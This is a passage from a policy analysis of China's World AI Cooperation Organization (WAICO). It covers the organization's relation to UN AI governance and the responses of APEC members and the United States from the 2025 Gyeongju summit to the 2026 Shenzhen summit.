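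Governments seem to want that kind of help. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and governments were the only group to put capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. WAICO's priorities match those of the governments that would join it, which is an argument for the organization. The match is also a reason for concern, because the public accounts describe no formal role for the outside groups that were more worried about safety.

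### Complement or competitor to the UN

Critics object that WAICO duplicates the UN's work or competes with it. Tanner and colleagues describe China's ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. WAICO's work does overlap with the UN's, since bridging the AI divide was one of the four themes of the Global Dialogue and the ITU already writes technical standards. The Dialogue's short mandate strengthens the objection. If UN members let it lapse after 2027, a permanent organization in Shanghai would be well placed to take over the subject, with China as host and probably the largest supplier of technology.

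China replies that WAICO will support the UN. The agreement cites the purposes of the UN Charter, and WAICO's programme includes carrying out the Global Digital Compact, in which UN members promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. The reference to the Charter is a weak safeguard because any organization can promise to follow purposes as broad as peace and international cooperation. To become a specialized agency of the UN, as the ITU is, an organization must make an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly must approve it. China has not announced a plan for WAICO to become one.

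Guterres gave the Chinese position its strongest support. At the launch he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua. His presence suggests that the UN's leadership did not see WAICO as a hostile project. But the phrase describes WAICO's origins and does not settle who should lead. In the same speech Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The General Assembly currently comes closer to meeting that standard than WAICO, an organization of 38 countries.

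WAICO also follows less directly from the 2023 initiative than "natural" suggests. The initiative called for an institution to govern AI through the UN, and China (2025) resubmitted the text to a UN commission for a meeting about two weeks after the Gyeongju summit. WAICO took up the initiative's concern for developing countries, but it is outside the UN and so far has no visible governing power. For now it complements the UN bodies more than it competes with them, mainly because it has not begun to work. The May 2027 session in New York will be a better test of China's intentions than the wording of the agreement, because UN members will then have to consider whether to continue the Dialogue, and China can press for its renewal or let it end.

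## How other APEC members responded, from Gyeongju to Shenzhen

A government can respond to WAICO by endorsing the proposal, attending an event such as the signing ceremony in Shanghai, joining by signing the founding agreement, or cooperating with China on AI elsewhere, such as in APEC. These responses are easy to confuse. Business Recorder (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported Xi's proposal at Gyeongju and the summit's declaration on AI in the same sentence, and a hurried reader could mistake the declaration for approval of the proposal. All 21 APEC members, including the United States, agreed to the summit's AI programme, but most have no known connection with WAICO.

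### What the leaders agreed at Gyeongju

The *Gyeongju Declaration* (APEC, 2025), the leaders' joint text, does not mention WAICO in any of its 25 paragraphs. In the paragraph on AI, the leaders endorsed the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for 2026 to 2030, and called for AI that is secure, accessible, trustworthy and reliable. Elsewhere they noted possible uses of AI in trade procedures, the creative industries, energy and health care.

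The programme reflected the agenda of South Korea, whose president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the summit and promoted what Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision* (2025) took as its headline. In the text of the Initiative, APEC leaders set three goals:

- helping economies adopt AI, through voluntary reviews of how ready they are and exchanges of policies that have worked;
- building skills among officials, businesses, workers and the general public, with attention to local languages and cultures;
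- attracting investment in data centres, networks and the electricity supply that AI needs.

Most of the actions begin with a verb such as "encourage", "promote" or "explore". The leaders set no targets or budget. They also acknowledged that members have different approaches to AI policy, which probably made the text easier for Washington to accept. The firmest commitment is that two APEC working groups will jointly review progress every year, with a final review in 2030.

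The Initiative does not mention WAICO either, although its second goal is much like the help with AI literacy that Xi offered APEC members in his speech. In it, the leaders acknowledged South Korea's decision to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and information exchange, which the country will fund and run itself. The centre would do regionally part of what China wanted WAICO to do globally. But South Korea had the advantage of being host, and in the same sentence the leaders acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", a phrase broad enough to include Chinese ones.

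Xi had not asked APEC to endorse WAICO, and no member had to take a position on it, so its omission is weak evidence of opposition.

### Which members have joined

No complete list of WAICO's founding members had been made public by early December 2026, so the overlap with APEC has to be worked out from partial lists. The most useful list of the 29 countries that signed on 16 July is in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These total 28, perhaps because Reuters counted China separately. Either way, at most one of APEC's eight members in the Americas and Oceania can have signed that day.

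Other reports list some of the signatories. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Ethiopia and Cameroon. TV BRICS, a broadcaster that covers the BRICS countries, has the longest list, which includes Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Oman, South Africa and Malaysia. With China, that makes 19 of the 29.

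Nine more countries joined within about a month, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Vietnam signed in late July. The table sorts all 21 APEC members based on this evidence.

| Position by early December 2026 | APEC members |
|---|---|
| Signed on 16 July | China, Indonesia, Russia |
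| Signed in late July | Vietnam |
| On one broadcaster's list of signatories | Malaysia |
| Has not signed | United States |
| No report of signing found | Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand |
| In APEC as economies, not as countries | Hong Kong, Chinese Taipei |

Malaysia has its own row because only TV BRICS names it. Some of the 13 members with no reported signature could also be among the later joiners whose names are missing. Attendance at the Shanghai conference is a poor guide to who signed. Thailand's leader praised WAICO there as a guest, but no Thai signature has been reported.

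At least four APEC members have signed, and probably five, which is about one in eight of WAICO's 38 founding members. Most of the founding members are therefore from outside the forum where Xi promoted the organization. This fits WAICO's focus on the Global South. Cao and Sun reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed that focus in November 2026. APEC includes many rich economies that need little help with AI skills. Apart from China and Russia, the APEC members that have signed are developing countries in Southeast Asia.

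Few APEC governments have explained their choice. MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* identifies the Indonesian signatory as Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, which suggests that Indonesia sees WAICO at least partly as an economic opportunity. *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), from the Indonesian state radio broadcaster RRI, emphasizes global governance, "human-centric development" and the UN Charter, but it relies on Xinhua, so it is better evidence of how China presented the organization than of why Indonesia joined. No stated reason from Malaysia was found.

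South Korea, Japan and Singapore are also not known to have signed. Their silence could mean refusal, but they could equally be waiting to see how voting in WAICO will work and who will pay for it. South Korea also has its own AI centre to promote. All three have close technology ties with the United States and helped found the US-led Pax Silica. That may have discouraged them from signing, though Kazakhstan joined both groups.

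### The American response

In September 2025, before Xi spoke at Gyeongju, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Five weeks later, the United States joined the other APEC members in endorsing the AI Initiative. The two positions are consistent because the Initiative gives nobody authority over anyone's AI. On the public evidence, WAICO has no such authority either, so Kratsios's objection does not fully explain American hostility to it, and China's leading role is the more likely reason.

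Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025, the month after the summit. *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026) describes its aim as trusted supply networks for what AI needs, including advanced chips, critical minerals, data centres and energy. Its seven founders were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel. Five of them belong to APEC, and none is known to have signed the WAICO agreement. The Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories by late summer 2026, according to The Next Web. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

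A government could want both the supplies that Pax Silica is meant to secure and the training that WAICO promises. The State Department evidently disliked this. In August, Reuters reported that the department had drafted a letter asking 35 countries to choose, which included the sentence "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

Accounts of the letter differ on how openly it targets China. El-Taher, relying on Reuters, writes that it warns governments that joining China's initiative could affect their current or future participation in Pax Silica. The Next Web reports that the draft names neither China nor WAICO and warns only against "duplicative initiatives", though the site considers the target obvious. Both say Washington had not sent the letter when they wrote, in August and late summer, so governments had nothing to answer yet. The letter also came too late to explain why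 Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were missing in July.

Countries would be hurt if the United States carried out the threat. El-Taher points out that the choice could affect a country's access to advanced chips, investment and data centres, and end years of balancing between American and Chinese suppliers. Indonesia and Vietnam have more to lose than Russia, which the United States already sanctions heavily.

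China's answer is that countries should not have to choose. In a position paper of 23 July, quoted by The Next Web, it said that all countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. China gives up little by endorsing this principle, because its technology spreads without any treaty. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, passed three billion downloads in six months.

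Washington also used the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and that the United States chairs this year. On 2 September 2026 G20 innovation ministers agreed a statement on emerging technologies, covering pro-innovation policy, workforce training, intellectual property, standards and investment in AI supply chains. China agreed to it, as did Japan and South Korea. The Washington Examiner commentary *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) calls the statement the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO, but China's agreement makes it better evidence that Washington will work with Beijing on AI where the terms are general and the United States leads.

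### China's year as host

China took over the APEC chair for 2026 with AI among its themes. Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen* reports that the Chinese official who presented the priorities asked members to work together on frontier technologies, make their standards compatible and share the benefits fairly, which is similar to what WAICO is supposed to do. It was unclear whether China would use the year to bring the organization itself into APEC.

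The best opportunity came on 24 July 2026, when China held an APEC High-Level Forum on AI in Chengdu, eight days after the signing in Shanghai. China chose the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All", which repeats the name of its 2024 capacity-building plan. The participants issued a statement on four areas of cooperation. The summary in APEC (2026), which does not mention WAICO, lists them as secure development, responsible adoption, a good environment for innovation, and broad participation in the benefits.

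The existing APEC AI Initiative got more attention. Eduardo Pedrosa, head of APEC's secretariat, told the forum that it gave members "a practical framework" for sharing expertise. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *APEC High-Level Forum Issued Statement on AI Development in the Asia-Pacific*, a Mexican university's summary, says participants also stressed putting the Initiative into effect. China did apparently gain something on open-source AI. In a translation carried by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026), the statement encourages members to support open-source models with strong security measures, while respecting intellectual property. This suits Chinese companies, but developers elsewhere can benefit too.

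### Xi's speeches in Shenzhen

Xi gave two main speeches at the summit in Shenzhen and mentioned WAICO in neither. The first, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), was to business leaders on 18 November 2026. In it he called for deeper cooperation "in the digital economy and AI", and the full Chinese text contains nothing further on AI. He also promoted a new international body, a World Association for Bay Areas Economic Cooperation, which would link regions such as the one around Shenzhen and Hong Kong, so he was evidently willing to use an APEC platform for a Chinese institutional proposal.

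The next day, in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, Xi (2026) called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked members to encourage the broad use of AI in an open environment for innovation. He did not mention WAICO, public goods, the AI divide, or AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", all of which he had raised a year earlier. In Shenzhen he treated AI almost entirely as a source of growth. He came closest to the old complaint about technology restrictions when he called for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for scientific cooperation.

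Xi said China would provide 20 million US dollars for APEC's practical cooperation, about one million for each of the other members if divided evenly, but he did not reserve any of it for AI. He also announced a Center for Asia-Pacific Community Studies in Shenzhen, for policy research, and "cooperation institutions" for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small businesses. The digital technology institution could take on AI work, but Xi gave no details and did not link any of the institutions to WAICO.

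### What the leaders adopted in Shenzhen

APEC (2026) published the leaders' declaration as the *Shenzhen Outlook*. WAICO does not appear in the Chinese text, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (APEC, 2026), which covers energy, food, forests and corruption. The leaders commended APEC's discussions of new technology, "including the APEC AI Initiative", and endorsed the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026).

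AI was less prominent than at Gyeongju, where the leaders gave it its own paragraph. In the English paragraphs on innovation, the term appears only in the name of the Initiative, and the leaders otherwise write of "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version is slightly more direct, warning against misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies" where the English warns against malicious misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". APEC works in English, so the English version is the better guide to what the members agreed.

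After the summit, Chinese state media collected praise for it. Trump, who attended this time, rated his visit "a 12" on a scale of ten, and Vladimir Putin called the summit "very successful", according to Global Times' *'Thank You, China' from world leaders is more than just a courtesy* (2026). Both men were praising the host. Putin's government had accepted the WAICO agreement that same week, but Trump's had spent the summer drafting a letter against divided loyalties.

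China's year as host therefore advanced APEC's own AI programme more than it advanced WAICO. The organization grew in 2026, but without help from an APEC decision. China may have seen little point in seeking one, since an argument with Washington over mentioning WAICO in the leaders' text could have spoiled a summit that Trump was attending. Beijing also did not need APEC to deliver its AI aid, as APEC is not among the six regional groupings to which Xi offered AI cooperation centres in July. It is less likely that China had lost interest, because Guo was inviting more countries to join WAICO only nine days before the summit began.

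Vietnam, the next host, has signed the WAICO agreement. In Hanoi on 27 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Nguyen Minh Vu named digital trade, economic resilience, digital literacy, supply chains and food security among the priorities for 2027. Xinhua's *China delivers successful APEC 2026 host year, says Vietnamese official* (2026) mentions neither AI nor WAICO in its account of his plans.
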